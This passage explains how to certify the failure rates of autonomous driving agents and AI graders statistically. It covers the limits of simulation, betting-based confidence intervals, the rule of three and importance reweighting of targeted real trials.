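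Simulating many miles can't make up for this. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) simulated 35.3 million miles of human driving with a model in which drivers' random deviations followed a bell curve. The simulation produced no crashes because the bell curve made extreme behaviour far too rare. At the real rate of about two crashes per million miles, there would have been about 70.

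Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use simulators in a different way, and their method shows where the limit comes from. To test the claim that the failure rate is *p*, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim before each real trial. With *y* equal to 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, a stake of λ multiplies the gambler's money by

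1 + λ(*y* − *p*).

If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The tester rules out any *p* for which the money reaches $20. Because the 5% limit covers the whole run of bets, the tester can stop whenever the interval is narrow enough. Simulators only help to choose the stakes, so a bad one makes the interval wider but never invalid. On average the intervals were about 52% narrower than those from nine other methods, or 10% narrower with no more than ten trials. Some of these tests used made-up probability distributions in place of simulators, so part of the gain must come from the betting method.

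If every real trial succeeds, the largest stake that can't bankrupt the gambler multiplies the money by 1/(1 − *p*) each time. After *n* trials the money reaches $20 only if (1 − *p*)ⁿ is 5% or less, which is the rule of three again. With this method, even a perfect simulator can't make a run of successes stronger evidence.

A similar result holds for AI graders. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if the share of human comparisons shrinks towards zero, more data no longer brings the usual gain in precision. Testers with a very accurate AI judge need fewer human comparisons, but they still need some.

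### Assumptions that could reduce the number

**A proven error bound.** Suppose engineers had proved that the real and simulated failure rates differ by at most 0.05 percentage points. Ten thousand clean simulated runs put the simulated rate below 0.03%, so the real rate would be below 0.08%. More simulated runs would then help by lowering the 0.03% limit.

The proof has to cover the agent's own actions over whole runs, and it can't rely on counting real failures, since that would take the thousands of trials it is meant to save. Known equations or measurements of single steps can supply such a bound for some physical machines. If engineers merely assume one, the certificate is no more reliable than that assumption. Chen and Weng make this point about an earlier method, and add that a cautious guess widens the interval. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) makes the same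 trade for AI graders. It assumes limits on the grader's error rates, which makes the estimates more precise but introduces a small bias.

**Real trials aimed at likely failures.** The company can also test dangerous situations more often than they occur and reweight the results, as with the logged approaches to the crossing. A situation *x* gets the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), its probability in deployment divided by its probability in the test. Suppose pedestrians step out from behind parked vans in 2% of situations, and the company spends half of its 100 trials on them. The van trials each get a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and the other trials each get 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. A failure in a van trial adds 0.04 percentage points to the estimated failure rate, and a failure in any other trial adds 1.96.

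If every failure involves a parked van, 60 clean trials with parked vans are enough. They indicate a failure rate below 5% in those situations, which make up 2% of the total, so the overall failure rate is below 0.1%. Without that assumption, the other 98% of situations would also need about 2,900 clean trials. Nearly all of the reduction in trials therefore depends on assuming that those other situations are safe.

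The logs may show how often each situation occurs, but the company needs other evidence that the remaining situations are safe. The simulator can't provide that evidence, because its results don't show where it wrongly passes an agent. Crash records and the failures of earlier agents are better guides. Every situation that might cause a failure needs some chance of a real trial, because reweighting can't replace missing data, as *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) also notes.

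Several methods both choose which cases to test and correct the resulting estimate. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) describes choosing the sampling distribution *q* to make the estimated crash rate as precise as possible, then adds control variates to the reweighted results. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) selects which cases get a real label and uses those labels to correct a predictor, while keeping the estimate unbiased. A company using either approach should still run some of its real trials in situations that nobody expects to go wrong.
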